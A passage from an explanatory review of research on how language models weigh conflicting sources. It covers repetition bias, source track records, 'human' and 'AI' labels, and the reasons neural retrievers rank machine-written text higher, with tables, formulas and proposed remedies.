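This weakness matters for search because anyone can publish the same claim on many pages. Schuster and colleagues cite a Moscow-based network of supposed news sites whose propaganda, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard, had reached Western chatbots. Deleting exact duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but copies on the web are often reworded, and a program that removed all similar pages would also remove those that had confirmed a claim independently.

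These figures may overstate the problem for models that reason before they answer, because the models tested had to answer immediately with a letter. A model that reasoned first might detect that two tables are identical and come from the same user. In the coin-toss test described earlier, reasoning first removed the effect of how the evidence was presented, but nobody has published the equivalent test for these tables.

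### Asking and training models to ignore repetition

The researchers first instructed the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess the credibility of those sources, and not let "simple repetition of information" influence their choice. This moved the models back towards the rankings they had shown without repetition, but only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, became consistent with its original ranking.

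They then trained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. The method uses two versions of the model. The teacher stays unchanged, while the student has a small set of additional parameters that training can adjust. For each conflict, the researchers made a prompt with one table on each side, $C'_U$, and another in which one of the tables appears twice, $C'_R$. Training minimised this loss:

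$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.7 when each table appears once. The first term pushes the student to give 0.7 for the same prompt, so that it keeps its source preferences. The second pushes it to give 0.7 when the social media table appears twice. With $\lambda=0.2$, the second term has four times the weight of the first. The final 200 training steps used only the first term.

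The training examples involved only newspapers and individual people, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The table compares the original Gemma with the trained version, averaged over seven training runs. All figures are in points.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
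| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

The first row shows a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias, with 72.5% of the original preference retained. This compares the trained model, with an added instruction to assess the credibility of the sources, to the original model without that instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training. The comparison also covers only one small model and one kind of table.

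Neither part of the loss uses the correct answer, so training makes the student reproduce the teacher's ranking of sources whether or not that ranking is right. It also made the student treat two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. That is an improvement if the users copied from the same place but a mistake if they checked the fact separately, and the tables don't show which happened.

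### Track records and independent reports

Zhang and colleagues supplied the information that those tables lack, including each source's past accuracy and where each report came from. In one of their scenarios, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The model is told that each observer made eight earlier reports, and that later checks confirmed seven of one observer's and four of the other's. GPT-6 Sol always followed the observer with the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B could name that observer but did not use the records when choosing an answer.

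How strongly should a reader respond to records of seven and four out of eight? If the observers make errors independently and only two answers are possible, the probability that the first is right when they disagree is

$$\frac{\frac78\cdot\frac48}{\frac78\cdot\frac48+\frac18\cdot\frac48}=\frac78$$

A reader with no other evidence should therefore side with the better observer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. The scenarios also include a trusted record of where things stood earlier in the day, and the other models might reasonably have given it more weight because the new reports in this test only partly identify the object in dispute. However, that doesn't explain why models that read the same text differed by up to 100 points.

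Some models that almost always picked the better record had trouble with ties. When both records were four out of eight, GPT-5.4 recognised the tie in 83% of cases, but when both were seven out of eight, it did so in only 4.3%. Grok 4.3 got every tie right. A high score for naming the better source therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has read the records accurately.

The benchmark tests how repetition and provenance, meaning where a report originally came from, affect models' choices. Its scenarios distinguish between an original record, such as a photograph or a log entry, and the messengers who pass it on. The researchers started with one messenger relaying one record, then made three changes in turn. First, the messenger repeated the report. Next, a second messenger relayed the same record in place of the repeat. Finally, the second messenger relayed a separate record instead. The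 table shows how many percentage points each change moved the models' choices.

| Model | Same messenger repeats the report | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

Only the last change, a separate record, adds evidence, and it had the largest effect of the three on all five models. GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal of ignoring the first two changes and responding to the third. Repetition moved GPT-6 Sol's choices in the opposite direction from the one a separate record moved them, which suggests that repetition made the report less persuasive. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most susceptible to repeated claims. The first two changes together moved its choices by 27 points, as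 much as the separate record did.

These results look much better than those of Schuster and colleagues, but the models are newer, and Zhang and colleagues' text also gives the origin of each message. The five models matched messages to their records at least 97% of the time. A web page that copies another often doesn't mention the original, so the newer models may still be vulnerable when they have to work out for themselves that two pages share an origin.

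How much a model responded to independence also depended on how the evidence was arranged. In a separate part of the benchmark, which varied source records, evidence quality and independence together, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. A model can also use one sign of reliability well and another poorly. In the same part, GPT-5.4 barely used the sources' records, but independence moved its choices by 70.2 points.

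The researchers also tested whether the wording of the prompt could make models use information they were neglecting. They ran three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios with four different additions just before the question. The first was irrelevant text, as a control. The second restated the facts about each source in a paragraph, and the third gave the same facts as a structured list. The fourth added a rule to that list telling the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, its independence and the time of the events. The table shows the effect of swapping the two sources' records, in percentage points.

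| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in a paragraph | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a structured list | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Structured list and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The two larger models responded to the facts when the prompt repeated them near the question, and responded much more strongly when the facts came with a rule for using them. Organising the facts into a list made little difference. The smallest model never used the records, though the rule increased its response to independent evidence. The larger models could use a source's record once the prompt explained how, so inability does not explain their original failure to do so. The researchers wrote this information into the scenarios, whereas a working search system would have to find it.

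### A ranking of types and a record for one source

Ranking government above newspapers and newspapers above social media is a reasonable default, but it reflects associations with words such as "registry" rather than knowledge of any particular source. Schuster and colleagues invented their agencies, so no model could have known how often the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights is right. The same ranking would apply to a registry that often makes mistakes. Schuster and colleagues give an example from a 1951 study by Hovland and Weiss. American participants trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on the subject of atomic submarines, whereas a rule that places newspapers above individuals would have ranked *Pravda* higher.

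A source's own record should gradually replace this default. Suppose a reader starts by treating any registry as if it had been right in nine of ten past reports, and any social media user as if they had been right in six of ten. The reader then sees eight checked reports from each. The registry got four right and the user seven, so the estimates become

$$\text{registry: }\frac{9+4}{10+8}=\frac{13}{18},\qquad \text{user: }\frac{6+7}{10+8}=\frac{13}{18}$$

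Eight reports from each source are enough to cancel the registry's advantage, and a ninth could put the user ahead. The starting figures are only illustrative, and a reader who trusted registries more firmly would need more evidence.

Schuster and colleagues told their models what type of source they were dealing with, but not its track record. Zhang and colleagues compared observers by track record and did not test different types of institution against each other. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to testing both. It compares human experts with algorithms, and some of its tests include past performance.

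In the main test, a model saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would predict better next. In the heart disease task, for instance, it chose between a cardiologist and an algorithm. The human had the better record in half of the trials, so a model that always bet on the better record would have chosen the human half of the time.

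The eight models, which date from 2024 or earlier, bet on the algorithm too often in all six tasks. They chose it 69.9% of the time for predicting student performance and 69.6% for predicting reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they picked the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the remaining cases. When the researchers presented both predictors as algorithms, the models chose the stronger one equally often under either name, so the error came from the labels "human" and "algorithm".

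The same models seemed instead to trust humans more when Bo and colleagues asked them directly. The models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 across 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music, with no information about performance. All eight models rated the humans higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised its rating, and calling it an "LLM agent" lowered it.

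Larger models made fewer mistakes in the bets. Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families, which bet on the stronger predictor even more accurately. Their remaining preference for algorithms was on the border of statistical significance. The ratings also changed, with the average gap between humans and algorithms close to zero and the newer models more often rating the algorithm higher. Any claim that language models trust people more than machines, or the reverse, should therefore state when and how the models were tested.

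### Labels that name a human or an AI

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked models questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. A typical prompt contained a short passage about a bank, asked whether the bank was nationalised, and added that nine domain experts had all answered "NO". Other versions attributed the same answer to nine friends or nine other language models.

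The three question sets tested reading comprehension, general knowledge that requires several steps of reasoning, and moral judgement. The researchers chose the attributed answer at random, so it was wrong about half the time, no matter who had supposedly given it. They tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when it was attributed to nine others.

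| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These percentages include mistakes the models would have made anyway. On reading comprehension, they answered between 10% and 12% of questions wrong when the prompt mentioned nobody else's answer. Attributing an answer to nine language models therefore raised the error rate by only about five percentage points, while attributing it to nine experts raised it by about 25, even though the prompt included the passage.

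This difference, which the paper's subtitle attributes to "human experts", did not extend to human friends, who had about the same influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the model under test changed its original answer on reading comprehension, it moved towards the human 91% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 40% of the time if the human was a friend. It changed its answer on only about 7% of questions with an expert and 4% with a friend.

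Expertise thus seems to matter more than being human. The experiment had no expert AI, but the higher ratings for an "expert algorithm" in the study by Bo and colleagues suggest the same. Following experts isn't foolish, since the models couldn't know that these ones were right only half of the time. It is more worrying that a bare claim of expertise, which anyone can type, changed answers that the models could check against a passage.

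Answers labeled "LLM" still had some influence. For Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the probabilities behind the final answers on the reading questions. When nine other language models gave a wrong answer, the log of that answer's odds rose by 3.70 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 40. Nine experts raised it by 7.97, a factor of nearly 2,900. The model usually gave the right answer such a high probability that a fortyfold increase in the wrong answer's odds didn't change its reply.

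A smaller test by Schuster and colleagues found no general distrust of AI. They attributed one of two conflicting tables to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to favor the assistant's table and larger ones the user's, except in the Gemma family, where models of all sizes favored the user's. These labels are ambiguous because chat systems use similar words to mark who is speaking. A larger model may have favored the user's table because it was trained to follow users' instructions, not because it treated the user as more credible.

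*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) looked at opinions instead of facts. Four models (o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, the war in Ukraine and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements, once with no source and once with each of nine source labels. The labels included "a person", people from particular countries, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models by name. Models had written every statement, whatever its label, so any change in a statement's ratings had to come from the label or from random variation.

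Without a label, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Nationality labels changed agreement the most. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model. Its average fell by about 6 points overall and by 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was labelled "a person" and 0% when the label was "a person from China". Its written reasoning included the claim that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model had used the label to decide which opinion the author ought to hold, which has little to do with the source's reliability.

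Labels that named an AI had smaller effects. According to *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news release on the version published in *Science Advances*, most of the models agreed slightly less with a statement when told that another AI had written it. One of the researchers calls this "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a broad conclusion to draw from a small difference in how much four now-outdated models agreed with opinions. The study didn't measure whether an AI label makes a model reject a factual claim.

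### Why a label and a style can have opposite effects

A model may agree less with a text labelled as AI-written, yet choose machine-written text when nothing identifies the author. Both can happen because the label and the style are different inputs. The label is a word or two in the prompt, and its effect probably depends on how those words were used in the training data, for example in articles about chatbots that invent facts. Style is in the wording of the passage itself, so it can lead the model to choose machine-written text even if the model doesn't identify the author as a machine.

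Mistral's ratings in the study by Germani and Spitale show that a model can respond differently to its own text and to its own name. When it had no information about the source, Mistral agreed slightly more with its own statements than with those of the other models. When told that it had written a statement, it agreed less on average than when it saw no label, even if another model had written the statement. A single general attitude towards its own writing can't explain both results, though both effects were small and, on one topic, the origin of COVID-19, labelling a statement as Mistral's raised its agreement.

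Researchers could measure the effects of style and label together by taking a human-written and a machine-written passage that give conflicting answers, and showing each with a human label, an AI label and no label. If the machine passage's style matters, a reader should favour that passage under every label. If the label matters, the reader should follow either passage less often when it is labelled as AI-written. None of the label studies described here did this. Germani and Spitale changed the label but used only machine-written text, and the earlier comparisons of human and machine text used no labels.

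Any distrust models have of the label "AI" offers little protection in ordinary search, because most machine-written pages don't carry that label. It could even penalise honesty, since a publisher that disclosed its use of AI might lose some influence over the model's answer, while one that used the same AI without saying so would keep any advantage from the AI's style.

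## Why search models rank machine-written text higher

A reader model receives only the passages that the retriever finds, so a preference in the search step affects which evidence it can use. Neural retrievers, which compare embeddings, often rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias. They have proposed several explanations, and the best-supported one concerns the retrievers' training examples.

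### How a neural retriever learns what is relevant

Most neural retrievers start out as a language model such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. Developers then train it further, often on MS MARCO, where people have marked passages that answer search queries. For each question, training uses one marked passage and several others, called negatives, that it treats as irrelevant. If $d^+$ is the marked passage, $d_1,\dots,d_K$ are the negatives and $s$ is the retriever's dot product, the contrastive loss is

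$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s(q,d_j)}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the marked passage being the relevant one. If that passage scores 3 and two negatives score 2 and 1, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the marked passage's score to 5 increases the fraction to 0.94 and cuts the loss to 0.07. Anything that widens the gap between the marked passage's score and the negatives' scores lowers the loss. If the marked passages happen to be better written than the negatives, a retriever can lower its loss by giving well-written passages higher scores.

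The choice of negatives therefore matters. In-batch negatives are passages that people marked as relevant to other questions in the same training batch, and they are usually off topic. Hard negatives are passages that rank highly in a search for the question, for example with BM25, but that nobody marked as relevant. The model learns finer distinctions from hard negatives, but some of them do answer the question, because people have checked only a small part of the collection.

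### Measuring source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues introduced the term "source bias" in work from 2023 and 2024, including *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then searched a collection containing both versions. A neutral retriever would favour neither version. In 2024, Dai and others extended the method to many existing search tests and called the result Cocktail. It covers web search, medicine, finance, scientific papers and fact-checking, and Llama 2 wrote the machine versions.

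Their measure builds on NDCG, a standard score for search quality that is higher when relevant passages are closer to the top. Researchers compute it twice for the same ranking, once counting only human passages as relevant and once counting only machine passages. They then express the difference as a percentage of the average:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}}-\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}}+\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}\right)}\times 100\%$$

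Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original finding with three retrievers trained on MS MARCO. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for human passages and 24.7 for machine passages when only the top result counted, a Relative Δ of −47. All three retrievers favoured the machine versions on both datasets tested, with values from −7 to −47. The paper's printed formula for Relative Δ leaves out the ½, but its figures include it.

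This measure depends on relevance labels, which are usually incomplete. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, illustrate the problem with an invented ranking of ten results. Human passages take six of the ten places, including the top two, but nobody has judged those two for relevance. The label-based score therefore favours machine text by 0.93 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues proposed a measure called NDSR, which ignores relevance and counts only who wrote the top $k$ results:

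$$\mathrm{NDSR}_c@k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{source}(d_i)=c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Here $c$ is either human or machine, and the weights make higher ranks count for more. Subtracting the machine figure from the human one gives ΔNDSR, which runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). If human passages rank first and fifth out of five, they have 47% of the total weight and ΔNDSR is −0.06. The drawback is that a useless page counts as much as a good one at the same rank.

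### Likeness to text generators, and predictable text

Dai and colleagues suspected that retrievers favour machine text because they resemble the models that write it. Both are neural networks of similar design that first learn to predict words. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) object in *Perplexity Trap* that this explanation leaves open what the two have in common and how it would raise a text's score. The explanation also implies that any retriever built on a language model should favour machine text, but several don't.

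Wang and colleagues proposed that search models rank machine-written text higher because it has lower perplexity, meaning that its words are more predictable to a language model. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures. At lower temperatures, a model picks unlikely words less often, so its text is more predictable. Human annotators found fewer differences in quality among these versions than between them and the originals. On three datasets, the search model ANCE gave higher average scores to the more predictable versions, and the correlation between perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual passages, though, so these correlations don't mean that perplexity has much effect on any one passage's score.

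Rewriting may also change the meaning slightly, so the researchers estimated the effect with a two-stage regression:

$$P_d=\beta_1S_d+\tilde P_d,\qquad \hat R_{q,d}=\beta_2\,(\hat\beta_1S_d)+\tilde R_{q,d}$$

$S_d$ is 1 for a machine-written passage and 0 for a human one, $P_d$ is the passage's perplexity, and $\hat R_{q,d}$ is the retriever's score. The terms with a tilde are what the regression leaves unexplained. The first stage predicts perplexity from authorship alone, and the second relates the score to that prediction. Across six retrievers and three datasets, $\beta_2$ was negative in 16 of 18 cases, so lower perplexity went with higher scores. It was statistically significant in ten of them, but in only one of six on SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers.

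Because authorship has only two values, $\beta_2$ is the average gap in score divided by the average gap in perplexity. Suppose machine versions score 0.6 higher and have a perplexity 20 points lower. Then $\beta_2$ is −0.03, even if the retriever is actually responding to shorter length or clearer structure. The method works only if machine authorship affects the score through perplexity alone, which is much of what is in dispute.

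Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the effect. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the retrieval loss and the word-prediction loss with respect to a passage's embedding are related by

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{retrieval}}}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}}=K\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}}$$

where all entries of $K$ are positive and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A small change that makes a passage more predictable would then also raise its score for a relevant question. The conditions are demanding. For instance, training for search must leave intact the link between embeddings and words that the model learned earlier. One consequence of the theory is that retrievers that predict words better should also search better. This held for the retrievers in their test, apart from Contriever.

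Xion and Nejdl tested whether retrievers give higher scores to passages with lower perplexity, meaning passages whose words the retriever can predict more easily. They reattached BERT's word-prediction layer to trained retrievers and compared the human and machine versions of each relevant passage. The version with lower perplexity scored higher only about half the time, as would be expected by chance. For Contriever on SciFact, it scored higher in 42.2% of cases, or 46.1% after training on MS MARCO. The perplexity values may be unreliable, because the reattached layer had learned to work with a different encoder. Still, the result counts against perplexity as the main cause of the ranking.

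### What relevance training teaches

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* looks for the cause in the training data. The researchers ran 13 retrievers on 14 Cocktail datasets. Five of the retrievers were trained on passages marked as relevant, mostly in MS MARCO. Another five were general-purpose embedding models, trained on a mixture of tasks. The remaining three were unsupervised, trained on raw text without relevance labels. The table counts the retriever-dataset pairs in which machine text had the advantage in the top five results.

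| Type of retriever | Machine text ahead | Range of ΔNDSR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance labels | 70 of 70 | −0.340 to −0.010 |
| General-purpose | 29 of 70 | −0.236 to +0.642 |
| Unsupervised | 16 of 42 | −0.348 to +0.428 |

The five retrievers in the first group consistently ranked machine text higher, but by a modest margin. Their averages ranged from −0.099 to −0.115, so machine text had about 55% of the weight in the top five results. The other groups were mixed. Among the general-purpose models, GTE ranked machine text higher on 13 datasets and BCE on only two. The groups overlap somewhat, since some general-purpose models also learn from relevance data.

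Length accounts for part of the preference. Cocktail's machine versions are usually shorter than the originals, and earlier studies had found that neural retrievers favour short passages. When the researchers used another model to write machine versions that were longer than the originals, the five retrievers' average preferences shrank to between −0.035 and −0.069. They conclude that length affects the size of the preference but not its direction, though four of the five retrievers lost at least half of their average preference. Because the longer versions put machine text at a disadvantage, versions of equal length would probably produce a preference between the two results.

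Comparing different retrievers can't isolate the effect of relevance labels, because the retrievers differ in other ways too. The researchers therefore took the three unsupervised retrievers and trained each on MS MARCO. These are some of the ΔNDSR values before and after:

| Retriever | MS MARCO, before | After | Natural Questions, before | After | HotpotQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
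| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 | +0.186 | −0.038 | −0.273 | −0.004 |
| E5 | +0.094 | −0.044 | +0.228 | −0.051 | −0.091 | −0.019 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 | +0.140 | −0.060 | +0.097 | −0.013 |

On MS MARCO, Contriever lost nearly all of its preference for human text but did not acquire one for machine text. Across all 14 datasets, machine text was ahead in 16 of 42 cases before training and 38 after. The score moved away from machine text in eight of the 42 cases, although the paper describes the shift towards it as consistent. In all eight, the retriever had favoured machine text before training and favoured it less afterwards, as Contriever did on HotpotQA. Relevance training seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whether they initially favoured human text or favoured machine text more strongly.

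The same training also made the models much better at searching. Contriever's NDCG for the top five results on MS MARCO rose from 0.504 to 0.676, and SimCSE's from 0.245 to 0.630.

### Traits that relevant passages and machine text share

According to the same paper, labels on human-written passages can teach a retriever to favour machine text because the passages marked as relevant share some of its traits. In MS MARCO, marked passages have lower perplexity and rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine text differs from human text in the same ways. The perplexity gap is 0.21 standard deviations for marked passages and 0.27 for machine text, while the gap in word rarity is 0.05 and 0.15. The likely reason is that marked passages tend to be polished text that answers a question directly, while the rest of the collection is more varied.

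A short derivation shows how such a trait gets into the score. For a retriever that minimises the contrastive loss perfectly, the score of a passage with meaning $m$ and surface traits $a$ is

$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_+(m\mid q)}{p_-(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_+(a\mid q,m)}{p_-(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are probabilities among marked passages and negatives, and $C(q)$ is the same for every passage. Suppose that, for a given question and meaning, 60% of marked passages are fluent but only 40% of negatives are. A fluent passage then gains $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ and a clumsy one loses the same amount. This is a sound inference on the training data, where a fluent passage really is more likely to be relevant. It stops being sound when the collection includes machine text, because a language model can write fluently whether or not the passage is relevant.

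The embeddings fit this account. The researchers subtracted each human passage's embedding from that of its machine version, then averaged the differences within each dataset to get a direction from human to machine text. With the retriever DRAGON, these directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.51 across datasets, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On most datasets, this direction also aligned with the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages more closely than random directions would.

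The evidence for particular traits is much weaker. Across about 57.6 million question-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and the retriever's score was between −0.033 and −0.021, depending on the retriever. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. For rarer words, the correlations were between 0.003 and 0.012. Most of the variation in such a sample comes from topic. Two versions of the same passage share a topic, so a weak effect could still decide which one ranks higher, but these figures don't show that perplexity or rare words do. The researchers call relevance training "a plausible contributor" to source bias and note that the traits involved may be hard to list.

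### Training that reverses the preference

If retrievers learn their preference from examples, different examples should produce a different preference. Xion and Nejdl trained unsupervised retrievers on human passages from SciFact or NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions, and separately on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. They tested each retriever on the dataset it had trained on. For Contriever, Relative Δ for the top result came out as follows, with positive values favouring human text:

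| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human passages from the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

On NQ320K, all four retrievers favoured human text after training on human passages, and three of the four favoured machine text after training on machine rewrites of those passages. The overall preference was very strong in the first case and strong in the second. On SciFact, which has only 1,408 training pairs, training on human passages gave mixed results, but all four retrievers favoured machine text after training on the rewrites.

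Training on human text can thus have opposite effects. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reports a contrary result for Natural Questions. A public version of the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, trained only on that dataset, favoured machine text on all 14 Cocktail datasets. Its average ΔNDSR was −0.263, more than twice the magnitude of the average for any of the retrievers trained on MS MARCO.

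One possible reason is that Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection. NQ320K has 307,373 training pairs but only 109,739 passages, so even their sample of 30,000 pairs probably included some of the passages that answered test questions. A retriever could have learned to recognise those passages in whichever form it was trained on, human-written or machine-rewritten. Xion and Nejdl instead think that the models overfitted to the style of the training text. Testing on passages that the retriever had never seen would help to distinguish between these explanations.

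Their results for MS MARCO also call for some caution. Contriever's figures come from a widely used public version, but the researchers trained the other three models themselves, and some became much worse at searching. E5's score for human passages on NQ320K fell from 33.2 to 11.2, and its score for machine passages fell from 19.7 to 13.3. The source preferences of such a weak search system may be a poor guide to those of the systems people use.

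### Searching by matching words

Word-matching methods such as BM25 have no encoder and need no relevance labels, so neither explanation applies to them. In earlier tests they tended to favour human text. Huang and colleagues tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight datasets, with passages rewritten by Llama 3. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the questions, because in many RAG systems a language model writes the search query. The table shows BM25's preference over the top 200 results, where positive values again mean a preference for human text.

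| Dataset | Human question | Question rewritten by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum answers) | +0.366 | +0.014 |
| MS MARCO | +0.346 | +0.194 |
| Natural Questions | +0.157 | +0.055 |
| HotpotQA | +0.118 | −0.016 |
| SCIDOCS | +0.042 | −0.035 |

The preference for human text weakened on every dataset and in some cases reversed. Huang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the wording of the questions matches that of the passages. Llama 3 often replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". If someone searches for "important causes", the word "important" raises the original passage's BM25 score but not the rewritten passage's.

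For one of the four methods, which scores a passage by how probable it makes the words of the question, they derive an upper limit on the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\le -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)+\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)$$

$P_Q$ and $P_D$ are the word frequencies in the questions and in the passages. The closer they are, the smaller the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the higher the limit. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher average score, but the data fit the prediction well. Across datasets and both kinds of question, the difference in divergence between human and machine text correlated with the preference for human text at 0.93 to 0.96.

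The finding also held for answers that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. With human questions, BM25 favoured human answers by 0.15, and the human answers were also closer to the questions in wording. A system that uses BM25 to offset a neural retriever's bias would therefore lose much of that benefit if a language model wrote the queries.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to test the training explanation is to choose negatives that resemble the marked passages in style. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* reports results for four versions of a BERT retriever, all trained on MS MARCO but with different negatives. Both columns show averages over the 14 datasets, and search quality is NDCG for the top five results.

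| Negatives | ΔNDSR | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch only | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Hard, but marked as relevant to other questions | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| In-batch and ordinary hard negatives | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Ordinary hard negatives only | −0.109 | 0.487 |

In-batch negatives are also marked passages, so they should be as polished as the passage the retriever has to pick. Using them alone removed about three-quarters of the average preference that the usual mixture produced, and search quality fell by about 4%. They are also easier to reject than ordinary hard negatives, which could have explained the difference. But in the second row, BM25 chose the negatives for their similarity to the question and the preference stayed just as low, so that explanation is unlikely. This is the best evidence that the style of the negatives matters.

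The averages make the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. If we ignore direction, the average size of the preference over three training runs fell only by about half, from 0.09 to 0.05. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical research articles, the retriever with in-batch negatives still scored −0.182. Search quality also fell unevenly, and on DL19, a set of web queries, NDCG dropped from 0.706 to 0.640.

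Wang and colleagues expected such a trade-off because their theory implies that better retrievers are more sensitive to perplexity, but it may not be inevitable. BGE, one of the general-purpose models, had an average ΔNDSR of only −0.013, while TAS-B, which was trained on relevance labels, averaged −0.115. BGE still searched better on 11 of the 14 datasets. The two models differ in much more than source preference, so this comparison shows only that a retriever can be good without consistently preferring machine text.

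A trained retriever can also be corrected without retraining, by removing the direction in its embeddings that separates machine text from human text. If $n$ is that direction, scaled to length one, each passage embedding $v$ becomes

$$v'=v-\langle v,n\rangle\,n$$

so that moving along $n$ no longer affects the score. The researchers estimated $n$ from 1,100 pairs of human and machine passages, none of them from the dataset under test. The share of the average preference that remained was 13% for ANCE, 39% for RetroMAE, 53% for coCondenser, 62% for TAS-B and 68% for DRAGON. The correction also worked on text by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, and reduced the preference in 23 of 25 cases.

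The paper gives no search-quality scores for this method, which is a serious gap. The researchers report that the direction they remove overlaps with the one that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, so removing it could also remove information that helps the retriever find the right passage.

Wang and colleagues correct the score instead of the embedding, by subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity:

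$$\tilde R_{q,d}=\hat R_{q,d}-\hat\beta_2P_d$$

In the earlier example, $\beta_2$ was −0.03. A human passage with a perplexity of 40 would gain 1.2 points and a machine version with a perplexity of 20 would gain 0.6, cancelling the machine version's 0.6-point lead. The researchers estimated $\beta_2$ for each retriever from only 128 training examples related to DL19, then applied it to other datasets. The table shows some of their findings, with preference as Relative Δ and search quality as NDCG (out of 100) for the top three results.

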